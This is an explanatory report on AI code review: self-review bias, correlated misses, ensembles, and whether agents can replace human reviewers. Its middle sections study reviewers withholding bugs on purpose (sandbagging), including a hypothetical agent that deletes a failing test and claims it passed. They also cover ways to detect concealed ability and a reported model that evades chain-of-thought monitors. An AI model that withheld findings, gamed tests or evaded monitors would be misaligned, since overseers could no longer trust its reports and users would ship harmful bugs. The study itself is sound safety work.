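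The researchers then removed docstrings, comments and type annotations and renamed the local variables, none of which changed how the code performed on its tests. Haiku's self-preference disappeared (Δ = −1.1 points). This also made many pairs identical, leaving 184 to judge, so the test could have missed a small preference.

The models could hardly recognise their own code. When asked whether they had written a given solution, they scored between 49% and 58%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-5 never said it had written a solution. When models had to pick their own solution out of two, most tended to choose the longer one. As a result, models that write long code appeared to recognise their own work, while those that write short code did worse than chance.

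This seems to conflict with Khullar and colleagues, who think self-attribution bias is strongest on a model's own patches because the model somehow recognises them. Both could be right, since a model might respond favourably to code it finds familiar without being able to report that it wrote it, and Barkhordar and Thapa's prompts never placed the code in the model's own turn. Neither study tests this explanation.

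The solutions tested averaged only 7 to 20 lines, and GPT-5 was the only flagship model among the five main judges, so the result may not hold for a strong reviewer reading a large change. If it does hold, assigning a different model as reviewer may not help, because that model may also favour well-documented code and be lenient towards a model that documents everything it writes.

### How well models find their own bugs

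Models find many of their own mistakes when they review in a separate step. *Broken by Default* (2026) returned 89 pieces of code to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. Z3, an automated theorem prover, had already proved each piece vulnerable. The models identified 70 of the 89 (78.7%), so they could often detect flaws that they had introduced themselves. But the test included no safe code, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%.

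*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared self-review with review by another model. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, each wrote solutions to 116 competitive programming problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's without running the code and had to return a final program. Hidden tests showed whether the draft and the final program worked.

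| Author | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Faulty drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 |

Switching to a different reviewer helped GPT-5.5's code but harmed Claude's, so a reviewer isn't useful just because it is a different model. Claude was the stronger programmer, and because the reviewer had to return a whole program, Claude could solve the problem itself. After Claude's review, GPT-5.5's drafts passed 89.7% of the time, slightly less often than programs Claude wrote alone (91.4%). The whole gain could therefore come from Claude's ability rather than from different blind spots.

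The fixes are weak evidence that a model may have the same blind spots when reviewing code as when writing it. Claude fixed five more of GPT-5.5's faulty drafts than GPT-5.5 did, but had no such advantage on its own faulty drafts. Claude wrote only ten faulty drafts, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Both reviewers also fixed a much smaller share of Claude's faulty drafts than of GPT-5.5's, presumably because problems the stronger model gets wrong tend to be hard.

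GPT-5.5's reviews may also do less harm in ordinary code review, where a reviewer that suspects a bug in a working function usually leaves a comment that the author can reject. Here, GPT-5.5's rewrite replaced the draft, and in one case it replaced a working solution with one that failed the tests.

### Why a second reviewer's misses must differ

The case against self-review is often put in terms of correlated errors. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family share training data and blind spots, so that combining them reinforces their errors instead of removing them. Without a separate specification, it adds, the reviewer can only check the code against itself. The argument is too strong if it means that self-review finds nothing, since GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 faulty drafts. But overlapping mistakes do limit the value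 of a second reviewer, as the first section noted. The share of bugs that both miss is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first missed)

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of bugs. If their misses are independent, the second also misses 30% of what the first missed, and together they miss 9%. If the second misses 80% of what the first missed, together they miss 24%, so the second review catches only another 6% of the bugs.

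| Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Bugs that both miss | Extra bugs caught per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (independent) | 9% | 21 |
| 50% | 15% | 15 |
| 80% | 24% | 6 |
| 100% | 30% | 0 |

Two reviewers can miss the same bugs even if they have nothing in common, because some bugs are hard for everyone. Suppose half of all bugs are easy, and each reviewer misses them 10% of the time, while the other half are hard, and each misses them 50% of the time. Each reviewer still misses 30% overall. But even if chance alone decides which reviewer misses a particular bug, both miss 1% of the easy bugs and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% in total. In general, if m is the chance that either reviewer misses a given bug:

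P(both miss) = (mean of m)² + variance of m

Here this is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. Shared training would increase the overlap, so assuming independence is optimistic for any pair of reviewers, especially a model paired with itself.

In Song's experiment, a fresh review by Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 of the 150 planted errors, and one by GPT-5.4 found 64. The two reviews found 35 of the same errors, and both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors but 69% of those that Claude missed.

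GPT-5.4 still added far more than a second, fresh Claude review did. It found 29 of the 94 errors that the first Claude review had missed, while the second Claude review found eight. Together, the Claude and GPT-5.4 reviews found 56.7% of the errors, and the two Claude reviews found 42.7%. But a single GPT-5.4 review also found 42.7%, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. On the 29 texts where the comparison was possible, one review from each model found 82 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance.

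These numbers are limited evidence about code review. Two thirds of the texts were tutorials and presentation scripts, and on the Python modules Claude had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4. The texts and the list of errors were in Korean, while 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English. The automatic matcher relied partly on shared keywords, so it may have failed to credit some of Claude's findings.

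*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection, but accepts that a model family may have correlated blind spots when it both writes and reviews code. It proposes running several agents, potentially based on different models, and approving a change only if they all agree. A bug then gets through only if every agent misses it, but any agent's false alarm can block a clean change. If two agents each independently flag 20% of clean changes, together they block 36%. A team should therefore count the extra false alarms as well as the extra bugs caught.

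### Mixing models or repeating one

CRBugBench tests code review on real pull requests. Yang and colleagues had several agents review each change independently, and another agent, the orchestrator, combined their reviews into one list. The reviews came either from repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Sol or from one run each of Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives recall@5, along with the cost averaged over both kinds of bug.

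| Set-up | Found before merge | Found after merge | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Sol review | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.8 |
| Three Sol reviews, combined | 68.0% | 53.6% | $6.3 |
| Five Sol reviews, combined | 70.4% | 53.6% | $9.8 |
| Three different models, combined | 66.8% | 52.8% | $6.2 |
| One Sol review, comprehensive prompt | 71.3% | 54.0% | $1.6 |

An ensemble of three Sol runs gained 2.4 points on bugs found before merge and 4.6 on bugs found after, while an ensemble of three different models gained 1.2 and 3.8. The two differ by only about five bugs in 500, so the results don't establish that repeating one model is better, and they give no evidence of an advantage from mixing models. A single Sol review using the prompt for more findings did at least as well as any of the ensembles, at about a quarter of the price of the cheapest one.

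Opus 4.8 alone found 70.0% of the before-merge bugs, but the mixed ensemble that included an Opus 4.8 review reported only 66.8%. Unless Opus 4.8 did unusually badly in those runs, the orchestrator must have dropped or demoted correct findings when it combined the reviews. The limit of five findings can't explain the loss, because the combined lists averaged only 2.9 findings for these bugs, about as many as a single review. The ensemble's result therefore doesn't show that the three models miss the same bugs.

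The experiment therefore measured how well one way of combining reviews works, not how much the models' misses overlap. Measuring the overlap would require counting the bugs that appear in at least one of the three reviews before the orchestrator edits those reviews. In the security benchmark described earlier, the agents together found about 13 percentage points more of the flaws than the best agent alone, so their misses differed. Running the best agent again might also have produced some of that gain.

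The mixed ensemble wasn't very diverse, since two of its three models came from OpenAI. A different model may also add little to a much stronger reviewer. When Yang and colleagues compared pairs of models, some newer models missed bugs that the older ones had caught, on what appears to be up to 8.9% of all tasks. For upgrades to Claude Opus 5, the figure was at most 1.2%. A team that already uses Opus 5 might gain little by adding one of the older models.

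None of these ensembles tests self-review directly. CRBugBench draws on pull requests from 2015 to 2026, so people presumably wrote most of the code, and a model may catch more of their bugs than its own. A team can check this by having two models write changes, then having each model review both sets in fresh sessions and comparing which known bugs each one misses. If a model misses more of its own bugs than the other reviewer does, but does no worse on the other model's bugs, a likely cause is that it has the same blind spots when writing and reviewing code.

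## Telling a weak review from an evasive one

Suppose a pull request adds a nightly job that charges subscribers. The code works on one server, but a configuration file elsewhere in the repository shows that the company runs two copies of the service, so every subscriber will pay twice. Four AI reviewers examine the change and submit identical reviews. Each suggests a clearer variable name, asks for a log message and doesn't mention the double charge. Their reasons differ:

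- One reviewer could not find the bug, because it can't work out how two copies of a program interact.
- One could have found it but did not look, because it never considered how many copies would run.
- One found it and dropped it as minor, because it assumed the copies would rarely overlap and its instructions ask for important findings only.
- One found it and withheld it, because reporting it would delay a release that the reviewer is trying to protect.

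A review is weak if it misses or misdiagnoses a defect that a competent reviewer with the same material would report, either because the reviewer can't find the bug or because it doesn't look. A review is evasive if it omits or blurs a problem the reviewer has identified. An evasive review need not be dishonest, since a reviewer instructed to leave out minor bugs may drop a serious one after misjudging its severity. Evasion is sandbagging only when the reviewer withholds the bug, deliberately performing below its ability. An omission can be called deliberate, without a theory of the model's inner life, if the model reports the bug when the release is not at stake and omits it when the release is.

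The subscribers pay twice in every case, but the remedy depends on why the review left out the bug. A team whose reviewer can't find such bugs needs a better reviewer, while one that doesn't look for them may only need a more specific question. If the reviewer finds bugs but drops them from its review, changing its instructions should help. If it withholds bugs, the team can't rely on anything it writes, including its answers to follow-up questions.

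The identical reviews can't tell the team which reviewer it has, so it needs some further observation.

| Further observation | Could not find it | Did not look | Dropped it | Withheld it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask what happens when two copies run | Wrong or vague answer | Explains the double charge | Explains the double charge | Unpredictable |
| Ask for every suspicion, however minor | Silent | Probably silent | Reports it | Unpredictable |
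| Repeat the review with no release at stake | Silent | Silent | Silent | Reports it |

In principle, these three observations separate all six pairs. The direct question distinguishes inability from not looking and from dropping. The request for every suspicion distinguishes not looking from dropping, and removing the stakes distinguishes withholding from the other three. In practice, withholding and inability are the hardest pair to separate, because a reviewer that withholds bugs might suspect a test and stay silent under all three conditions, and it would then look the same as a reviewer that can't find the bug.

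### Bugs that models explain only when asked

An informal test from March 2026 suggests that models often fail to raise problems they can explain. Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped* describes over 3,000 trials in which five models wrote code for ten common tasks and then reviewed it in the same session. The models raised the critical production failure about 13% of the time, but explained it every time the author asked about it directly. The source is one author's blog post and has not been peer-reviewed. In a note with the version posted on X (KatanaLarp, 2026), the author lists the models as Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex-5.3, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, all with extended reasoning switched on.

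One task closely resembles the double charge. The models wrote a program for running scheduled jobs and added a lock, which stops two threads in one copy of the program from interfering with each other. In their reviews, the models called the locking reasonable. Four of the five never mentioned that two copies of the program would run every job twice, and the fifth mentioned it in 8% of its reviews. When asked what happens if two copies run, all five explained the problem.

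The rate varied a lot with the type of failure. In another task, the code retried failed requests after fixed waits, which can make thousands of clients retry at the same moment and overwhelm a recovering server. Between 4% and 63% of reviews raised this problem, depending on the model. Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate, but it raised a thread-safety problem in 99% of its reviews of a different task. According to the post, models were worst at raising failures that depend on how a company deploys the code rather than on the code itself.

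The post concludes that the models already knew about the failures, but its evidence doesn't establish that. A question such as "What happens if 1,000 clients hit this simultaneously?" gives the model the hardest part of the diagnosis, the condition under which the code fails, and leaves it only to work out the consequence. The direct answers show that the models could explain a failure when given a strong hint, but the 13% figure shows that they seldom identified the condition themselves. The post opens by claiming that it is enough to ask what could break in production, yet the questions it quotes all name the condition. It does concede that targeted questions will always find more than open ones.

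The post also doesn't report asking the same questions about code that handles the condition correctly, so a model that predicts failure whenever someone mentions 1,000 clients would also have scored 100%. Some of the silence may have been reasonable if nothing in the task suggested that two copies of the program would run.

The paper argues that reviewing in the same session gave the models their best chance to notice a problem. Self-attribution bias suggests the opposite, so a fresh reviewer might have raised more than 13%.

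The text of a review can reveal little about why the review is wrong. In one example, a model wrote a function that exports a database table by loading the whole table into memory, then praised the function in its review for streaming the rows one at a time. When asked about a table of 500 million rows, models calculated that the data would take about 500 GB and recommended streaming. The false praise was probably a careless misreading, but a reviewer deliberately hiding the problem could have written the same sentence.

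### Bugs that reviewers find and then drop

The best available evidence on dropped bugs comes from CRBugBench. Yang and colleagues ran four models on it with both the default prompt, which encourages reporting only important findings, and the comprehensive prompt described earlier. Here are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Bugs and prompt | Recall@5 | Findings | Words in review | Output tokens | Minutes |
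|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found before merge, default | 65.6% | 2.7 | 340 | 10,400 | 3.7 |
| Found before merge, comprehensive | 71.3% | 3.9 | 530 | 15,700 | 5.6 |
| Found after merge, default | 49.0% | 3.6 | 430 | 16,300 | 5.2 |
| Found after merge, comprehensive | 54.0% | 5.4 | 710 | 22,100 | 8.1 |

Sol's recall@5 rose by about five points on both kinds of bug. The obvious explanation is that Sol had already found these bugs and the default prompt led it to leave them out, since, as noted earlier, it probably didn't read more code. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also gained between four and six points on each kind of bug, so chance is unlikely to explain the gains. Claude Opus 5 gained almost nothing, perhaps because its default lists were already long and it dropped fewer bugs.

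The main reason for doubt is the increase in output tokens, which include the model's reasoning as well as the review. They rose by more than 5,000 per task under the comprehensive prompt, but the review grew by only 200 to 300 words, or a few hundred tokens. Sol also took about 50% longer. It evidently did more work, and it may have found the extra bugs during that work. If so, Sol missed those bugs under the default prompt because it didn't look for them, and it didn't leave known bugs out of its review.

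The GPT-5.5 results are somewhat better evidence for filtering. Recall@5 rose by 4.2 and 5.2 points, although reviews took barely longer and used only about a quarter more output tokens. Some extra thinking could still have contributed to the gains.

A direct test would search the model's reasoning from the default runs for the known bug. If the bug appears there but not in the review, the model found it and left it out. Yang and colleagues compared the files agents opened with the files they discussed, but they don't report searching the reasoning for omitted bugs. The test would be easier for a product such as Anthropic's, where one step proposes candidate findings and another rejects some of them. A company with access to the rejected candidates could look for the bug among them.

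### Testing for concealed ability

Most research on withholding comes from another field, the testing of AI models for dangerous abilities, where a model that hides what it can do could seem safer than it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes the most relevant experiment, a blind contest. One team prepared five models. Two concealed ability on some tests and three were honest, though some of the honest ones had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. Another team had to work out which models were concealing ability and on which tests, which covered reasoning, programming, science questions, computer-security puzzles and noughts and crosses.

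The investigators had 160 person-hours for the first phase. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts, examine the models' internal activity and compare each model with a small model they knew to be honest. They classified one of the five models correctly, fewer than the two or three they would have got right on average by flipping a coin for each.

The investigators relied mainly on the models' outputs, which led them both to miss concealment and to suspect models that were concealing nothing. One of the concealing models, code-named Cedar, made mistakes that looked like those of a weaker model. Asked to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones, it counted the trombones once and answered 8 instead of 11. The investigators wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar."

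Meanwhile, the investigators suspected all three honest models. One of them, Yew, was a copy of the small trusted model, padded to look larger. The investigators expected a larger model to do better, so they put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95%, though the contest's scoring rules probably encouraged high figures. Trying different prompts didn't help, because irrelevant prompts also raised honest models' scores, and the investigators never found a principled way to tell suspicious gains from innocent ones.

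Probes on the models' internal activity did better. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in activations, the long lists of numbers a language model produces as it works. The investigators trained probes to distinguish the activations of a model told to play an honest character from those of a model told to play a dishonest one. The probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests, which turned out to be right. But harmless habits such as double negatives also triggered them, and they failed on the other concealing model, Oak, which underperformed only on the security puzzles. Without knowing the answer, the investigators couldn't tell which scores to trust. A later paper, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), cites further work in which probes varied between models and generalised poorly across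 types of deception.

In the second phase, the investigators could also train the models. They trained the suspect model repeatedly on a stronger model's correct worked solution to one test question. This is a form of elicitation, which means prompting or training a model to show its full ability on a task. The training restored Cedar's performance, and the investigators identified Cedar correctly. They ran out of time to train Oak on the security puzzles, but a later test showed that one demonstration would have restored its performance too.

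A single solution can't teach a model much science, so training on one example probably works by pushing the model to use ability it already has. But honest models don't always use all their ability either. They may reason too briefly or handle a tool badly, and a good demonstration corrects that too. One honest model gained 10 points on the science questions, and the small trusted model gained 10 on some of the reasoning questions. Oak's gain on the security puzzles would have been about 35 points, although it had concealed only about 13. A jump after training therefore doesn't prove concealment, and its size doesn't show how much the model was concealing.

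After the second phase, the investigators had still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use training to remove possible sandbagging, since that is easier than detecting it. Most teams can't do this with a code reviewer because they don't control its training. The training may also need demonstrations of exactly the right kind. Training Oak on other tasks didn't improve its performance on the security puzzles, so showing a reviewer how to catch a missing null check might not get it to report payment bugs again.

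The experiment involved only two concealing models, both built from Llama 3.3, and tests with clear right answers. Models that conceal something on their own could be easier to catch, because they might reason about it openly, or harder, because they might resist the training. The experiment is good evidence that reading a model's outputs can fail badly as a way to detect concealment, but it doesn't show that commercial code reviewers conceal anything.

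### From a missed bug to an accusation

After a serious bug gets past a strong reviewer, someone may argue: "It can find such bugs, it missed this one, so it withheld it." The argument sounds plausible partly because it states only the first of the four premises it needs:

1. The reviewer can find bugs like this one.
2. It found this one.
3. It chose to leave the bug out of the review.
4. It did so to serve some aim.

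The evidence that the reviewer can find such bugs is usually its record on other bugs, but two bugs of the same type can differ greatly in difficulty. A reviewer that catches a double charge in a ten-line diff may miss one that depends on a configuration file it never opened. Yew's case shows how overestimating a reviewer's ability can make an honest failure look suspicious. Asking the reviewer about the bug afterwards doesn't settle whether it could have found the bug itself, because the question reveals part of the answer.

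A reviewer that can find a bug may still miss it in a particular review. With 70% recall, it misses 30% of known bugs even at full effort. Results also vary between runs of the same model. In Song's experiment, Claude's second review found errors that its first had missed, but that is no reason to think the first review withheld them. The agent may also have run at a low effort setting or relied on a misleading description.

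If the bug appears in the reviewer's notes but not in the final review, a verification step, a cap on minor findings or an agent merging several reviews may have removed the finding. The model that wrote the final review may never have received it.

Finally, a reviewer may leave out a bug on purpose without any hidden aim. It may have made an error of judgement, such as thinking the bug trivial, doubting its own diagnosis or assuming that another part of the system prevented the failure. It may also have been following the team's instructions, if they discouraged uncertain findings.

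A calculation shows how weak a single miss is as evidence. Let w be the share of bugs that a reviewer would withhold, and r its recall when it is trying. Then:

P(withheld | missed) = w / [ w + (1 − w)(1 − r) ]

Nobody has measured w, so suppose for illustration that it is 1 in 1,000. A reviewer with 70% recall that faces 1,000 bugs would then withhold one and honestly miss about 300, so the chance that it withheld a particular missed bug is about 0.3%. That chance rises to about 2% with 95% recall and 9% with 99% recall. A missed bug is therefore stronger evidence of withholding when the reviewer is better, because honest misses are rarer. But even for a reviewer far better than any in CRBugBench, an honest miss would still be a much more likely explanation unless withholding were fairly common.

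### Patterns that would be harder to explain innocently

A pattern of misses that benefits someone would be more worrying than any single miss. Suppose a company sells both a coding agent and a reviewer, and the reviewer catches 70% of bugs in other code but only 40% in code from the company's own agent. The company benefits from those extra misses, but the same gap could appear if the reviewer and the agent share blind spots.

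An auditor can rule out shared blind spots by keeping the code and the bug the same and varying only the consequences of reporting it. One version describes the code change as an experiment, and the other says that a report would delay the company's release. If the reviewer reports the bug only in the first version, the consequences affect whether it reports the bug. This could still be innocent, because Shahriar and colleagues found that a sentence about stakes can change how willing a model is to flag anything. The comparison would be more convincing with bugs that the reviewer reports in, say, 20 out of 20 neutral reviews, because a slightly higher threshold for flagging shouldn't make it omit them.

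*Propensities Please* (2026), a study of models that behave differently under oversight, makes a similar comparison with data-analysis questions. The model answers them with and without a note saying that it must score low to stay deployed, because models that score too high have their ability to sabotage research removed. A model that consistently answers correctly only without the note is probably holding back. In code review, stronger evidence would be an agent that writes a test, sees that the changed code charges a customer twice, deletes the test and approves the change. It would be very hard to find an innocent explanation if the review also claimed that the test had passed.

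Auditors can also look for misses in the wrong places. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the ability θ of a test-taker and the difficulty b of each question on the same scale:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The parameter a measures how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. Suppose a reviewer has θ = 1 and two bugs both have a = 1.5, but one is easy (b = −1) and the other is hard (b = 2). The reviewer should catch the easy bug 95% of the time and the hard one 18% of the time. If the two results are independent, the reviewer has about a 78% chance of catching only the easy bug and about a 0.9% chance of catching only the hard one. Catching only the hard bug once means little, but many such reversals would suggest that something other than ability affects the results.

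Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this idea on models instructed to behave differently on part of a safety benchmark. The method caught at least 80% of these cases at a threshold that would also flag 10% of ordinary models. It works best for selective underperformance, because a model that does worse on everything just looks less able, and an auditor would need an earlier measurement of its ability to notice the drop. Nobody appears to have tried the method on code review, where a gap in training could also cause unexpected misses. For example, a reviewer that has never seen a particular payment library may miss bugs involving it that look easy to a person.

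Forensic psychologists use a related sign to detect people who fake memory loss. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that someone who doesn't know the answers to a two-choice test gets about half right by guessing. Someone who does much worse must recognise the right answers to avoid them. An auditor could show a reviewer 20 pairs of faulty and repaired functions and ask which function in each pair is faulty. A reviewer who was guessing would get three or fewer right only about 0.1% of the time.

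But a consistent misconception can also produce a score below chance, for instance if the reviewer always judges the longer function to be correct and the longer one is always faulty. A reviewer could also hide its ability by answering at random. In the paper's experiment, small models instructed to underperform tended to favour particular answer positions rather than avoid the right answers. A normal score on such a test is therefore only weak evidence that a reviewer isn't hiding its ability.

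The studies of AI code review discussed so far report no case of a reviewer deliberately withholding a bug in ordinary work. Yang and colleagues attribute the individual failures they explain to missing knowledge and to misplaced trust in the author's claims or the existing code. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that withholding doesn't happen, because the studies didn't set out to detect it and their benchmarks gave the models little reason to do it. But a team investigating a missed bug should start with the explanations Yang and colleagues give, because there is evidence for them.

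### Limits of reading the model's reasoning

Many of these checks would be simpler if an auditor could read the reviewer's reasoning. Current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought that contains "this will charge customers twice, but I won't mention it" is strong evidence that the model found the bug and left it out of the review. If the bug doesn't appear there, that is much weaker evidence that the model missed it, because a model can reach a conclusion without writing it down.

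Models' reasoning may also be getting less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

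These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, and the company also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. But monitorability also fell compared with earlier models in OpenAI's standard tests, according to a passage of the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions in a 9 September change log entry that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

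OpenAI calls for ways of auditing models that go beyond their chains of thought. For a code reviewer, an action log is a useful addition, because opening a file or running a test leaves a trace whether or not the model writes about it. If the log shows that the agent ran the billing job twice and saw two charges, the auditor can tell that it had the evidence without reading its reasoning.

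## Whether AI review can replace a human reviewer

Replacing human review with AI review saves developers time, but the team misses any problems that only they would have caught. In *The End of Code Review* (June 2026), Martin Monperrus of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology argues that the tradeoff is now worthwhile for most changes. He reports no new experiments but draws on earlier work to argue that coding agents detect the same kinds of defects as people, consider more of the project, don't tire and can fix what they find, all at a lower cost.

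His proposal is narrower than the title suggests. Agents would approve routine features, bug fixes, dependency updates and restructuring, while people would still decide on high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be accountable. Yang and colleagues conclude from CRBugBench that agents aren't ready to work without human supervision, but they would also let agents handle narrow, low-risk changes. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about ordinary features and bug fixes.

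### Testing the premises

Agents report the kinds of defect that people look for, including logic errors, security faults and slow code. But detecting "the same kinds" isn't enough to replace a human reviewer, because an agent could find one bug of each kind and miss the next 99. It must also detect defects at a similar rate, and the evidence Monperrus cites doesn't establish that agents do. One of his two sources describes a model from 2022. The reference for the other may be mistaken, because its title matches *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) but its authors and year don't. The 2024 study didn't compare the defects that agents and people find.

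AI reviewers can miss almost all of the concerns that human reviewers raise. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied changes to instruction files, the text files that tell coding agents how to behave in a repository. (Wenhao Yang is not the Yang of CRBugBench.) They tested Codex with GPT-5.5, OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,962 valid concerns that human reviewers had raised. The tools had access to the whole repository and found between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns. Completeness and factual accuracy made up 24.6% of human reviewers' concerns and 5.4% of AI reviewers', while surface structure made up 2.8% of human reviewers' concerns and 19.0% of AI reviewers'.

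These instruction files are prose, so the result is weak evidence of how well the tools find bugs in code. The test also gave the tools no credit for finding problems that people had missed. Monperrus could fairly reply that his argument is about code, where detection rates have risen quickly. But 69% of the pull requests that changed an instruction file also changed other files, most often code, so a team that hands over code review may end up handing over the review of instruction files too.

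The premise about context is true of access, since an agent can read the full files, the tests and the project's history, while a busy colleague may read only the diff. However, agents in CRBugBench opened the faulty file far more often than they identified the bug. Some of what a reviewer needs may also be missing from the repository, such as a promise to one customer or the cause of last year's outage. Monperrus would probably answer that teams should write such things down, and he argues that design documents protect a system's architecture better than comments on individual changes do. But he also says people should still review any change whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given, and a team may not know which changes those are until one causes a problem.

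Human reviewers' attention is uneven. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which 106 participants were more likely to find a bug if its file came early in the list. An agent doesn't get bored, but it does stop, and only 3.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs in CRBugBench reached turn 50. Monperrus could reply that a team can pay for more effort, which does raise detection. He also calls agent reviews instantaneous and deterministic, but Claude Opus 5 took about ten minutes per review, and the same model can report different bugs on a second run.

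Agents have become much better at repairing code. On SWE-bench, the share of real GitHub issues they could resolve rose from about 1.7% in early tests to more than 70% by late 2025. But each task describes a problem that somebody has already found, and skill at repair doesn't help with a bug the reviewer misses. A repair can also break working code, as GPT-5.5's rewrites of Claude's programs did. Monperrus would have the agent run the tests after each repair, which is a sensible safeguard, but a bug that reaches review has often passed the existing tests.

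### Whether people still review AI-written code properly

Even a mediocre AI reviewer could replace human review if the human review achieved nothing. Monperrus claims that human review achieves almost nothing when agents write the code. He says people approve long, plausible changes because they look right and pass the tests, and the review queue grows as agents write faster. He supports the claim that approval becomes a formality with a 2015 paper on code review at Microsoft, written long before coding agents existed.

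More recent evidence is mixed. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. They also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which reviewers of agent-written code approved more and commented less over time. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code, so people evidently don't always approve such code with little scrutiny.

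AI reviews, like human ones, can be a formality. In their study of instruction files, Yang, He and Zhou classed 18.9% of human reviews as approvals without scrutiny and 39.5% of AI reviews as superficial, meaning they described the change without judging it.

The savings may also be smaller than Monperrus suggests. Citing a study of Google, he says review takes 10% to 15% of developers' working hours in large organisations. Cihan and colleagues, apparently citing the same study, give a figure of 3.2 hours a week, or 8% of a 40-hour week.

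### What 50%, 71.9% and 82.1% mean

Yang and colleagues report that humans alone caught 50% of the bugs in CRBugBench, the best agent caught 71.9%, and the two together would catch 82.1%. Human reviewers had caught half of the benchmark's bugs before merge and missed the rest, so the 50% follows from how the benchmark was built and doesn't measure how well people review. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the agent is a better reviewer than a person.

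The combined figure also follows from this design. Let h be the share of bugs in the sample that people caught before merge. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of those and 64.2% of the rest, so:

People alone = h

Opus 5 alone = 0.796h + 0.642(1 − h)

Both = h + 0.642(1 − h)

With h at 0.5, the last line gives 0.5 + 0.321, or 82.1%. In other words, it is the half that people caught plus 64.2% of the other half. Changing the mix of bugs changes all three figures:

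| Share of bugs that people caught | People alone | Opus 5 alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 67.3% | 71.4% |
| 50% (CRBugBench) | 50% | 71.9% | 82.1% |
| 80% | 80% | 76.5% | 92.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 78.1% | 96.4% |

The case for replacing human reviewers is strongest where they catch few bugs. Human reviewers outperform Opus 5 if they catch more than about 76% of bugs. If a careful team catches 90 of every 100 bugs, replacing its reviewers with Opus 5 would raise the number missed from 10 to about 22, while using both would lower it to about 4. If a team catches only 20, replacement would lower the number missed from 80 to about 33, and keeping the human reviewers as well would catch only four more.

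Yang and colleagues say they saw nearly equal numbers of before-merge and after-merge bugs while building the benchmark, which partly supports the even split. But those counts depend on their filters and leave out unreported bugs. The researchers also acknowledge that the split would differ in projects with stricter or looser review. A team would need its own value of h, and the table's figures would still rest on the assumption that the agent's two detection rates don't change with the quality of the human reviewers.

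### What each side catches better

Yang and colleagues also used their regression to compare the kinds of bugs people and agents catch. People did better than agents on maintainability problems (odds ratio 2.7) but worse on severe bugs (0.45) and on reliability bugs (0.59), such as a service that fails under load.

This division of labour is plausible, but the sampling probably exaggerates it. A maintainability problem that reviewers miss, such as a confusing class structure, rarely produces a bug report. If someone does report it, the researchers' filters are likely to remove it, because they discard refactoring requests and issues that describe no faulty behaviour. The maintainability problems left in the sample are therefore mostly ones that people caught. Severe bugs, by contrast, are overrepresented among those that people missed, because users report a missed crash but may never report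 a missed cosmetic fault.

There are other reasons to expect agents to be weaker on maintainability. The default prompt includes an instruction to report only important findings, and Opus 5's lead over other models was smaller on pull requests that restructure code. A team could explicitly ask its agent to look for maintainability problems, but CRBugBench doesn't show how well that would work.

### Developers who start from an AI review

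The figure for "both" assumes that the person and the agent review separately and then pool their findings. In practice, the AI's comments are often already on the page when the person starts reading. Tufano and colleagues tested this situation in a controlled experiment with 29 developers, who averaged 11 years of programming experience. The experiment used GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus, which was far weaker than current AI reviewers.

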